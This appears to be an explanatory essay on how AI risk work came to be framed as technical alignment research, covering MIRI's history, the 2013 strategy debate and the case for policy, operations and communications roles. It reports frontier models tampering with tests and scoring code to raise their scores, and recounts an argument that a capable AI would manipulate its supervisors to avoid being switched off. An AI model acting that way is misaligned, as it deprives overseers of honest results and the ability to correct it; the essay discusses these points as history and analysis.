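# Why AI risk work was framed as technical alignment, and the case for non-technical roles

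## What counts as technical and non-technical work on AI risk?

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI), especially large-scale harm, such as people losing control of very capable systems or a few people using them to take power or make weapons. Mathematicians and programmers work on it, and so do lawyers, civil servants, event organisers and press officers. But for most of the field's history, its members described the central task as a technical one, which they called alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

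### The alignment problem

Developers train many AI systems through reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and gradually shifts towards whatever behaviour brings the highest total. The difficulty starts when the developer has to express an aim as a numerical reward, which may not match that aim.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case from Coast Runners, a boat-racing computer game. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the agent was supposed to finish the race as quickly as possible, but it also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track. Such rewards are meant to make a long task easier to learn. The agent could collect more of them by going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly, so it did that instead of completing the course. The program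 worked as written, and the agent maximised the reward it was set, but that reward did not match the intended goal.

This fault has a mathematical remedy. DeepMind's researchers pointed out that intermediate rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, every position *s* has a score Φ(*s*), and a move from *s* to *s′* earns Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). The agent gains for moving forward and loses the same amount for moving back, so a closed loop earns nothing. This stops the intermediate rewards from distorting the goal, but somebody still has to specify the goal, which the researchers added can itself be hard.

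Far more capable systems behave similarly. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, gave recent models programming and AI research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by altering the tests or scoring code, or by getting hold of the answer the testers used to check their work.

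A boat going in circles does no damage. The fear behind alignment research is of a similar mismatch in a system that can make and carry out plans of its own. In the worst case that 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes, such plans would cost humanity its influence over the world. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives careers advice.)

### What the jobs consist of

Technical alignment research is mathematical, computational or experimental work on how to build aligned AI systems. 80,000 Hours describes this work as a spectrum, from running experiments on existing models, which involves a lot of programming, to proving theorems and reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

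Ten researchers described their routines in *What is it like doing AI safety work*, a set of interviews from around 2022. Alex Turner spent about six hours of an experimental day writing code, one hour reading and one or two in conversation. He split his theory days fairly evenly among reading, writing and thinking. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, had meetings on three days a week and tried to keep the other two free. Some of his experiments needed data from human contractors, so he built the interface they used and checked that they had understood the task. Ethan Perez said a project took about a month to settle on an idea, one to six months of coding and experiments, and another month to write up whatever worked.

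The ten were not a random sample, and the job has changed since. In 2026 the AI Security Institute, the UK government's team for studying the risks of advanced AI, was recruiting people to investigate whether tests of AI models can still be trusted. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement required applicants to be able to build and supervise AI agents and verify the quality of the agents' work. Besides experiments, the duties could include reviewing developers' safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and turning technical findings into advice for officials.

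Non-technical work, by contrast, is work on AI risk whose main skill is not machine learning, software or security, such as advising on policy. In *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, Miles Brundage (2024) wrote that as a manager of policy researchers at OpenAI he spent a disproportionate share of his time in meetings, and also read, wrote internal memos and papers, and commented on other people's drafts. Before he became a manager, he spent more of his time leading single projects from start to finish, usually over several months. Advisers inside government do less research and more persuasion. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, they draft wording that will hold up, learn which agency controls what, and brief politicians who lack the time to become experts and so rely on people they trust. These advisers need not be machine-learning researchers, but they must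 understand the technology well enough to engage seriously with it.

Operations staff keep an organisation running. In *Operations in AI safety*, the programme and operations manager of Catalyze Impact, which helps people found AI safety organisations, listed a year's tasks. They included building a system to track and score applicants, interviewing candidates, dealing with the venue, paying reimbursements, working out how to match co-founders, and handling data protection. The manager describes many shallow tasks with constant switching between them, and calls the work the opposite of research in that respect. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes a different job at the senior level, where a chief operating officer shares in the strategic decisions and then builds the management, hiring and pay systems to carry them out.

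Communications work varies by employer. At the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on dangerous technology, the *Communications Associate* (2026) would spend about 30% of the week on the press, 30% on social media, 30% on coordinating designers and internal systems, and the rest on whatever came up. At FAR.AI, a research institute, the *Senior Communications Manager* would work with researchers to turn papers into accurate summaries, and would also manage embargoes and draft briefings. FAR.AI required five years of communications experience but listed familiarity with AI, technology or policy only as an advantage.

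### Work that needs both kinds of skill

These job descriptions overlap, since the government researcher briefs officials and the press officer has to get a technical result right. In some areas the overlap is so large that neither label fits well. Many of these areas belong to AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) calls technical analysis and tools that support such governance "technical AI governance". The paper separates this work from alignment research because it aims to let outsiders assess an AI system, verify claims about it or enforce a rule on it, rather than to make the system itself safer.

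Policy on computing power ("compute") requires both technical and non-technical work. The US Department of Commerce administers export controls on advanced chips. Lawyers and diplomats can write a rule about who may buy a chip, but the rule is hard to enforce if nobody can tell where the chip went or what it is computing. Reuel and colleagues list locating chips and verifying what they compute as open technical problems. They also note that hardware built to monitor the largest AI projects could be used to spy on people who use the same chips legitimately. Engineers cannot settle whether to accept that risk, because it is a political decision.

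Technical standards raise a similar difficulty. Policymakers in several countries have taken up the idea of watermarking, which adds a signal to AI-generated content that people cannot perceive but a detector can. Reuel and colleagues found it unclear whether the methods available in 2024 could achieve what the policymakers wanted. Someone writing a useful standard therefore has to understand both the rule's purpose and the detector's weaknesses.

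The information security problems on the same list include preventing model theft and making hardware resistant to tampering, which call for cryptographers and hardware engineers. But a developer also has to decide which employees may have access to a model and vet them. The AI Security Institute's researchers must pass a criminal record check and obtain a basic security clearance before they start.

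Model evaluation, the testing of what AI systems can and will do, may be the clearest mixture of technical and non-technical work. According to METR's *Careers* page, the organisation runs experiments, but it has also contributed to standards for evaluation and helped to propose frontier safety policies, the written commitments that most major AI developers have now adopted. In the autumn of 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic, as well as Chris Painter's testimony to the US Senate. It also reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks with a colleague from another organisation looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertisement also includes experiments that feed into the design of the company's own safety policy.

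### Problems, solutions and people

The word "technical" can describe a problem, a solution or a person, and arguments about AI risk often slide from one to another.

A problem is technical when the obstacle is that nobody knows how to build or measure something, as in the boat race. Concentration of power is mostly a non-technical problem. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave it as an example of a social and geopolitical danger in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. A company whose AI workforce outnumbered all human workers might control that workforce perfectly, and the danger would lie in what the company used it to do.

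The type of problem does not determine the type of solution. If nobody knows how to align a system, governments can ban companies from building it, which is a legal response to a technical failure. Watermarking is a technical response to deception, which is a social problem. Reuel and colleagues warn against relying on technical fixes alone when a dispute is partly about values. They also accept that many governance problems may need mainly non-technical solutions, such as giving countries affected by AI a proper place in international decisions.

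Some definitions of the alignment problem specify what kind of solution counts. 80,000 Hours' guide to technical research defines the "alignment problem" as finding a *technical* way to prevent misalignment. By that definition, a law that kept a misaligned system off the market might avert a disaster without solving the alignment problem. The definition suits a guide to research careers, as long as readers don't infer that only researchers can reduce the risk.

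Brundage dislikes describing people as "non-technical" at all. He considers the label ill-defined, says that people often apply it inaccurately to those from under-represented backgrounds, and objects that it treats skills as fixed. He sees technical ability as a messy cluster that includes practical experience with AI systems, command of the jargon, mathematics, coding and knowledge of the research literature, and says that nominally technical people are also weak in some of these. His objection applies more to classifying people than to classifying jobs, because a press officer's job requires a different main skill from a research engineer's, whatever else the press officer can do.

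People also move between technical and non-technical work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* describes former technical staff, met by its author, who now work in communications, policy or operations because they think those areas need them more. The author had earlier gone to graduate school for medieval history, assuming that the field needed only technical talent and money.

### Two meanings of "AI safety"

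The field's name adds to the confusion, because some writers use it for technical research alone and others for the whole effort. *Alignment and safety part one*, by one of the founding research directors of the UK institute, traces how usage has shifted. The author's 2021 doctoral thesis said that "AI safety" was until recently the usual term for *technical* work on reducing existential risk from AI, the risk that it destroys humanity, and that "AI alignment" had since become more popular. By the author's account, the field adopted the word "safety" around 2015 partly to gain legitimacy, since it also covered ordinary problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Usage has since shifted again. A researcher recently told the author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and the author suspects that the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

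People disagree about whether the broad or the narrow meaning of "AI safety" came first. In 2024 Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* argued that grouping different concerns under that name would expose them all to toxic political argument. Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, replied in the same article that the term had always been broad. She said that university researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had done the early work, and that the British government's new institute had tried to narrow the subject to technical questions about future systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus among scholars on what makes a research topic part of the field.

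The broad sense of "AI safety" is more useful for comparing kinds of work, since "technical alignment research" already names the narrow one. The choice matters because a claim that AI safety employs few people, or mostly needs engineers, can be true of that research but false of the whole effort.

### The two claims

Critics of the technical framing make two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the field framed AI risk too narrowly by treating it as a matter of alignment. The second is that people without machine-learning skills can do much of the needed work.

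In the interview with Qureshi, Todd says that people easily equate AI with "the alignment challenge" and conclude that only technical researchers can help. He expects something broader, like the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and lists openings in operations, communications and government. He still thinks misalignment and loss of control are the most important and neglected risks.

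The claim that the field framed AI risk too narrowly and the claim that it needs non-technical people could each be true without the other. Even if alignment is the whole problem, the field could employ many non-technical people, because research institutes have to recruit staff, raise money, run events and explain their results. 80,000 Hours remarks that none of this requires linear algebra. If the field did frame the problem too narrowly, the neglected work might still demand scarce technical skills. Todd says that protection against engineered pandemics mainly needs engineers and people who can build companies, and checking a chip's location also takes technical skill.

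The two claims also need different evidence. The first depends on whether a catastrophe could still happen even if AI systems were aligned. The second depends on what organisations lack, what non-technical staff have achieved, and how much one more of them would add. Someone who favours concentrating on technical research can accept every claim about hiring and events and still hold that position. On that view, a good manager makes researchers more productive, but this achieves little if the researchers have no workable method.

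Jobs that don't require machine-learning skills can still require knowledge of AI. The operations manager at Catalyze Impact thinks most operations jobs require only a vague understanding of the organisation's work, not the ability to follow a research paper. 80,000 Hours expects much more knowledge for senior posts, because a chief operating officer has to make decisions that depend on how soon powerful AI might arrive and what it might do. Well-defined tasks, such as building a personnel or computer system, usually require less.

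## Why did the first AI risk organisations choose technical research?

People who feared an AI catastrophe treated it as a technical problem long before there were capable systems to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The founders at first wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI says it shifted to the alignment problem in about 2003, after Yudkowsky had given up that assumption.

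### Benevolence as a design problem

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to design an AI that would act benevolently. By "Friendly AI" he meant that a system able to make plans in the real world should behave in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. He argued that a design could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because AIs might improve far beyond the human level and such a safeguard would eventually fail. He also argued that designers should not assume they could restrain the system by force. Safety therefore had to come from the goals that the designers built in.

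Yudkowsky also thought that people misjudged AI by imagining it as human. Science fiction writers portrayed AIs as enemies, allies or comrades, and he attributed all these portrayals to human social instincts, which an AI would not necessarily have. On this view, whether an AI would rebel depended on how people designed it.

Yudkowsky handled moral disagreement in a similar way. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would send the cars to whichever side was in fact safer. The example works only if both parties share the same underlying value, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no interesting real issue that people argue entirely in such terms. When values differ, somebody has to decide whose values the machine will follow. *Coherent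 Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at, and made the choice of values part of the design too. Roughly, the AI should work out what humanity would want with more knowledge and clearer thinking.

*Creating Friendly AI* covers policy in about 13 of its 278 pages. Its table of contents marks "regulation" and "relinquishment" with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus sign.

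The institute had a technical goal, but much of its early work was non-technical. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's activities as "research, education, and conferences". For years the institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference, and taught courses in rational thinking.

### The case for local action

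Yudkowsky (2008) explained why a small group might have to solve the problem itself in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter. Yudkowsky's draft dates from August 2006, well before the current generation of AI. He sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need:

- A unanimous strategy fails if one person or small group refuses to cooperate.
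- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the world's governments.
- A local strategy needs enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.

He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades and some luck, and people overrate their chances because history books focus on the movements that had an impact. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than changing global politics. He therefore thought local strategies were ordinarily the most plausible.

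The right strategy for AI depends on how much damage one bad system could do. A majoritarian strategy could work if the first advanced AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few dangerous ones. Researchers would then copy one another's successes, and a law could require them to publish their safety plans or penalise them for damage.

Suppose instead that one AI passes some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving its own design, and soon becomes powerful enough either to destroy humanity or to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect. A law that most developers obeyed would not protect anyone, because a single careless project could kill everyone. A small, careful group could in principle make everyone safe by getting its own AI past the threshold first, but doing so without a fatal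 mistake would be extremely difficult.

To show how quickly this might happen, he imagined an AI that thought a million times faster than people, ordered custom proteins by post and had the beginnings of molecular manufacturing within about a week. He presented this as his own speculation. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely but said he could not calculate the odds precisely.

His best argument holds even if those odds are low. A group that prepares for a sudden jump can switch to persuading the majority if progress turns out to be slow, and still use its technical results. If a group prepares only for slow progress and a sudden jump comes, it has no second chance. But this argument conflicts with his own estimate of how long politics takes. If a political movement takes decades, a group that waits to see whether AI develops slowly may start one too late.

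The case for a local strategy therefore rests on three premises. One project's AI must be able to pull far ahead of all the others. A small team must be able to build that AI safely before a larger, less careful project finishes. And governments must be too slow or indifferent to change the outcome.

### Why MIRI moved to mathematics in 2013

People were also discussing other approaches in these years. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, began a series of essays, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, with a list of open questions, including how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and how to deal with governments and companies. In one reply, a researcher connected with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University suggested that AI companies own shares in one another, that investment funds require disclosures about AI, and that someone reward developers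 for publishing interim results. He also reported that his Oxford colleagues put the overall risk at perhaps 10–20%, based on multiplying their estimates for each step, such as whether AI was possible this century and whether it would then improve explosively. They were less convinced than the Singularity Institute that AI outweighed every other danger.

In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and prioritise mathematical research on Friendly AI (MIRI 2013). It explained that more outreach might add little, and that Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a prestige that MIRI lacked. MIRI still valued good strategy research, and staff member Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all year on it, but few people knew enough to do it well. Strategy research also mixed several disciplines and depended on assumptions that other academics rejected, whereas a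 mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's fears. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it online.

MIRI gave the "Löbian obstacle" as an example of such a problem. Suppose that an AI reasons in a formal system *T* and must decide whether to build a successor that also reasons in *T*. To trust the successor's proofs, the AI would have to prove, for every statement *P*, that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this for a given *P* only if it can already prove *P* itself. If *T* could prove it for every statement, *T* could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. An AI that requires this guarantee can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system, and their successors would have to be weaker again.

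MIRI postponed philosophical problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, because nobody could yet state them clearly, though it hoped to turn them into mathematics eventually. So MIRI chose its research partly by which problems it could put into a form that other people would work on.

### The October 2013 conversation

Six months later Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called a meeting about MIRI's plans. He brought two other critics: Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser represented MIRI. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. (Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell.)

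Yudkowsky's explanation was short. Civilisation was not dealing with the problem, he did not expect that to change, and so MIRI should "just go do it". Muehlhauser said that his own reasons for moving from strategy to technical research were more varied, and gave five:

- MIRI had to start making technical progress because nobody else would.
- Some strategic insights would come only from trying to build Friendly AI. For example, he wanted to know how many possible AIs were even worse than one that turned the world into paperclips, and how close they lay to a Friendly design.
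- Technical problems attracted more intelligent people than strategy did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too. He was recruiting workshop participants for a reading group on the draft of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Academics took technical research more seriously.
- Other organisations now covered strategy, community-building and rationality training.

Only the first two reasons are about AI risk itself. If Muehlhauser was right about them, the research was worth doing even if it attracted no recruits or academic interest. The appeal to clever recruits and academics would apply to any elegant mathematical problem, useful or not. The last reason, the division of labour, holds only while other groups do the remaining work well. It also means that MIRI could specialise in mathematics without believing that everybody should.

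Outsiders could confuse these motives, as happened with the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky told the meeting that the problem might turn out to have nothing to do with how people eventually build AI. He valued it because it was precise enough for others to start on, and he had great difficulty finding such problems. MIRI had chosen it partly to help with recruitment, but Steinhardt, an informed outsider, took the choice as a judgement about where the danger lay. He had heard Yudkowsky's explanation several times and had still assumed that MIRI saw the problem as a real obstacle, if a minor one.

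Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also doubted MIRI's view that safety had to be built into an AI from the very beginning. He argued that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building it in from the start makes the technical problem smaller but requires much more outreach to persuade developers. On this argument, persuasion could partly substitute for technical research, a possibility that Yudkowsky's division between local and majoritarian strategies had obscured.

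Amodei questioned whether opaque components made a system dangerous. He suggested that an AI could explain its proposed steps and draw on human feedback as it went. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently capable system would have reasons to manipulate its supervisors, because it would be better able to achieve its goal, whatever that was, if nobody switched it off. If designers blocked one dangerous tactic, the system would find another unless they had aligned its values. He was also doubtful about testing. An AI that made people happy by making them smile might pass ten thousand trials, then gain new powers and cover the world with smiley faces. The trials would have shown only how it behaved before it had those powers. Steinhardt answered that a system with such a crude understanding of the world would fail long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky thought it could understand the world well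 and still have the wrong goal.

Karnofsky accepted that the problem was extremely hard, so he thought a small team could not solve it. He wanted it to become an academic field like string theory, with many excellent researchers outside MIRI's control. He also preferred to work on the philosophical questions later, with more advanced AI to experiment on. Yudkowsky could not see how a whole field would learn to build a Friendly AI without someone learning to build a dangerous one years earlier. Muehlhauser conceded that it was "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a non-profit could finish before the rest of the world.

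Yudkowsky doubted that academics would do the work well, because people who proposed designs for Friendly AI rarely tried to break their own ideas the way computer security experts do. Karnofsky thought academics would apply their normal standards of criticism to their ideas once they took the subject seriously. Amodei thought Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because it used poor thinking about Friendly AI as evidence of his own rare skill when the subject's importance was itself under debate.

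### How the premises have fared

Yudkowsky told the meeting that he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, which people could plot on a chart. AI has since developed more gradually than he feared. Several companies have released increasingly capable systems, and some failures have appeared while still small, such as the tampering with tests that METR found. Steinhardt was also right about the technology when he replied to Yudkowsky, who thought that neural networks had "lost", that they were the most popular thing in the field. Today's leading models are neural networks. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how people would build them when he said that developers put performance first and tried to understand their systems afterwards.

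None of this rules out one developer gaining a sudden lead by being first to cross a threshold. The threshold that mattered most in the 2008 argument was AI that improves AI, and AI agents have only recently begun to do a substantial part of AI research.

The premise about a small team has fared worst. An early critique, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, argued that developers who ignored friendliness would probably finish before anyone with a provably friendly design, and that even such a design would pick up errors when people built it. MIRI never came close to building one, and in 2020 it reported that the research its leaders had been most excited about had largely failed. Yudkowsky gave a hundred million dollars as an example of a difficult but achievable budget, whereas *What if we just didn't build AGI?* (2025) puts that year's spending on AI research and development at hundreds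 of billions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things that people can.) A small group might still discover a method that larger developers adopt, but Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he had never had much hope of handing safety results to an unrelated project.

The cost of building AI also affects his classification. He thought halting a technology tended to require unanimous agreement, since a single defector could ruin everything. That is convincing if anyone with the right idea could build a dangerous AI, but far fewer parties need to agree if building one takes enormous sums and specialised chips.

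Yudkowsky's view of governments has also turned out to be largely wrong. In 2013 he ranked five dangers from easiest to hardest for officials to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and Friendly AI. He thought officials could understand the first three but not the last two. He also doubted that a president would now act on a scientist's letter, as Roosevelt did on Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, saying it was not that hard to win over powerful people once experts described a technology as a matter of national security. Amodei recalled that DARPA, the US military research agency, had once declined to fund some synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

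Governments have since acted on AI, as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US export controls on chips show. But Karnofsky also expected countries to cooperate once they recognised a technology as dangerous, and the evidence for that is weaker. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues against the belief that powerful nations should hurry to build advanced AI before their competitors. The paper's announcement calls this belief unfortunately common. A government that holds it takes AI seriously but could still make the danger worse.

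### Wei Dai and the race to build Friendly AI

In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had debated these questions online since the early 2000s, listed three harmful "founder effects" that he thought Yudkowsky had left in the field. The first was the assumption that the main plan should be to race to build a Friendly AI before someone built an unfriendly one. The second was the belief that metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, was already solved, and that decision theory was therefore the most important open philosophical problem. The third was the conviction that academic philosophers were bad at their jobs and that alignment researchers could solve the necessary philosophy as they went along. Wei Dai admitted that he had benefited from some of this, because it made his own interest in decision theory seem important.

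Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, defended "racing", by which she meant working as fast as possible, not beating rivals. She saw no conflict between this and a ban on unfriendly AI, and added that governance could only provide more time. Another participant objected that calling something the main plan gives it priority for money and people.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, then argued that MIRI's plan of around 2013 had been a bad one even if alignment had turned out to be easy:

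- MIRI would have built its own controversial philosophy into a machine that changed the world.
- A small team could not have been confident that it had found every hidden safety problem. If it was careful it would never have launched the AI, and if it launched anyway it would have been reckless.
- Success would have given a small group enormous power.
- Most of the world would not have agreed to this.
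- The plan encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and drew attention away from calls for a pause.

Some of these objections were made at the time. Wei Dai had opposed the plan since 2004, when he suggested publicising the dangers of AI and looking for ways to raise human intelligence. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, he pointed to the poor record of past attempts to solve philosophical problems and argued that one team was very unlikely to find complete and correct answers to a whole range of them.

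The researcher Steven Byrnes wrote the fullest defence, which he described as about three-quarters his honest opinion. He thought Wei Dai had confused building a Friendly AI with warning people about AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had heard a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor. MIRI could have pursued its research without either event. Byrnes guessed that DeepMind's founders had expected MIRI to fail, so they would have had no reason to race against it. This is a good reply to the charge that the plan to build a Friendly AI started the race, but it doesn't settle whether the publicity did.

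Byrnes also argued that the other objections apply to anyone who builds such a system. An international project would also have hidden safety problems and put a few people in a position to seize power. He believed that somebody would eventually build superintelligence because it required ideas more than computing power. He therefore thought critics had to offer a better plan to show that MIRI's was wrong. Wei Dai preferred to delay AI and raise human intelligence first. Byrnes replied that existing geniuses had done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe, and that more geniuses would probably speed up both.

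Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, questioned whether MIRI had ever had such a plan. In his experience, it had tried to make technical progress, build a public research field and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. He objected particularly to a phrase about taking over the world, which Wei Dai then removed. But others in the discussion found a video, online by 2011, in which Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that "someone" meant the institute. At the 2013 meeting he was less definite, saying the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement. The evidence supports Wei Dai's account of Yudkowsky's early intentions, though Habryka's description may fit MIRI's later years better.

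Another defender thought that a team could reasonably try to solve the problem, check its answer many times, and build nothing if it failed. Wei Dai replied that cryptographers have published security proofs, their whole research community has examined them, and years later someone has found a false assumption. A small team working quickly and in secret would have had less protection against its own mistakes.

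Most of Wei Dai's objections concern a small group that launches a world-changing AI on its own authority. Those objections don't apply to a researcher who publishes an alignment method for others to test. He criticises the field because MIRI and its supporters, in defending the plan for such a launch, dismissed arguments about trust and power that were unrelated to the difficulty of alignment. The field's warnings then came to depend almost entirely on technical difficulty.

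## How did technical research become the standard AI safety career between 2014 and 2022?

MIRI stayed small, but its belief that AI risk was mainly a technical problem spread to universities, companies and career advisers. Most of its mathematics did not spread, and people who joined the field after 2014 more often ran experiments on neural networks. Many were also more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) is typical of this outlook. Aschenbrenner found it plausible that only about 300 people worked full-time on technical safety research, and he thought the field was not on track. But he called alignment "an ML [machine learning] problem, one we can do real science on" as models improved.

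### Three influential documents

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought AI risk to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). Many of his examples concern instructions that go wrong. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells one about a machine that has to make a million paperclips and then shut down. The machine can never be certain it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting and to turn the whole planet into counting equipment.

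In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the problem of giving an AI the right values a challenge for the next generation's best mathematicians. But he also wrote a chapter on races between developers and the case for collaboration, and at the end of the book he recommended strategic analysis and building a community of capable people and donors.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. With it came a list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. In the part on the near future, economics and law came before computer science, with questions about unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The part on the distant future dealt with AI that might outperform people at most mental tasks, and had four headings:

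- Verification: does the system meet its formal specification?
- Validity: could it meet the specification and still do something unwanted?
- Security: can outsiders manipulate it?
- Control: can people correct it once it is running?

All four are technical. The list therefore included plenty of work for lawyers and economists on the AI of the 2010s, but had no section for them on the kind of AI that Bostrom feared.

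*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that researchers could study AI accidents without mentioning superintelligence, and that bringing it in could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Its authors included Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both questioned MIRI's plans in 2013. The paper used the example of a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid breaking things, or shut off its own cameras so that it saw no mess. The robot might also try something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or apply in a factory what it had learned in an office. It also had to learn from people who could check only a little of its work. The paper included policy in a short list of related problems, alongside fairness, privacy and misuse.

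A doctoral student could now work on AI safety without accepting Yudkowsky's view of the future, and publish the results at an ordinary machine-learning conference. Progress in AI also helped. Burden et al. say the success of neural networks from 2012 gave people a better idea of what advanced AI might look like, and that experiments then became more common in a field that had been largely theoretical.

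### Grants and company jobs

Holden Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007. He later recalled that MIRI's lack of endorsements from relevant experts had been "the most important data point about it". He changed his mind after *Superintelligence* won over some well-known people, including machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015.

The early grants favoured established institutions. MIRI received $500,000 in 2016, while Russell's new centre at the University of California, Berkeley received about ten times as much. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the OpenAI deal. OpenAI's founding donors had pledged a billion dollars, but TechCrunch reported that only about $133 million arrived. By that figure, Open Philanthropy supplied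 more than a fifth of OpenAI's charitable funding.

Dewey, who by then worked on these grants, explained in 2017 that MIRI's approach had little support among AI researchers and so would attract few new people. Personal ties may also have mattered. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

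All these grants went mainly to technical work, so they show a preference for machine learning over MIRI's mathematics, but not for technical over non-technical work. Open Philanthropy also funded policy research. In 2019 it gave $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, more than it had given OpenAI.

Developers could offer salaried jobs next to the most advanced systems, which think tanks could not. At first few people wanted these jobs. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) recalls that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, its technical safety team had trouble recruiting because it took AGI so seriously, and it mainly hired people without a traditional machine-learning background. OpenAI also had safety researchers, and in 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, with safety research as its stated purpose.

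### Career advice and AI governance

80,000 Hours recommended non-technical work as well as technical research. Its 2017 profile of AI risk suggested technical research, policy and strategy research, and supporting jobs in the organisations that did this research. That year it also published a guide to AI policy careers by Miles Brundage. In 2018 it described operations management as one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

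The technical path was easier to follow than the policy path. 80,000 Hours published a guide in 2018 by Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain, that explained how programmers could enter the field as engineers without a doctorate. Applicants could practise by reproducing published results, and employers could look at their code. People who hoped to advise a government on a technology that did not yet exist had no comparable exercise.

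AI governance was also becoming a field. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. He divided the work into three areas:

- The technical landscape: how fast AI may progress, what it will be able to do, and how hard it will be to make safe.
- AI politics: how companies, governments, researchers and the public will compete or cooperate.
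- Ideal governance: what institutions people would want if they could agree on them.

He listed dangers that would remain even if AI were perfectly obedient, such as extreme inequality, stronger dictatorships and war between great powers. He also wanted the people who build AI to have the time, incentives and institutional support to build it well. So there were serious governance questions, and money to work on them, several years before AI became a major political issue.

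But Dafoe also confirmed the division of labour in his agenda, writing that AI safety dealt with the technical questions of how to build AI, while AI governance dealt with the institutions around it. A student who asked how to work on "AI safety" would therefore hear about machine learning, even from someone who thought politics was just as important.

### Calls for other kinds of people

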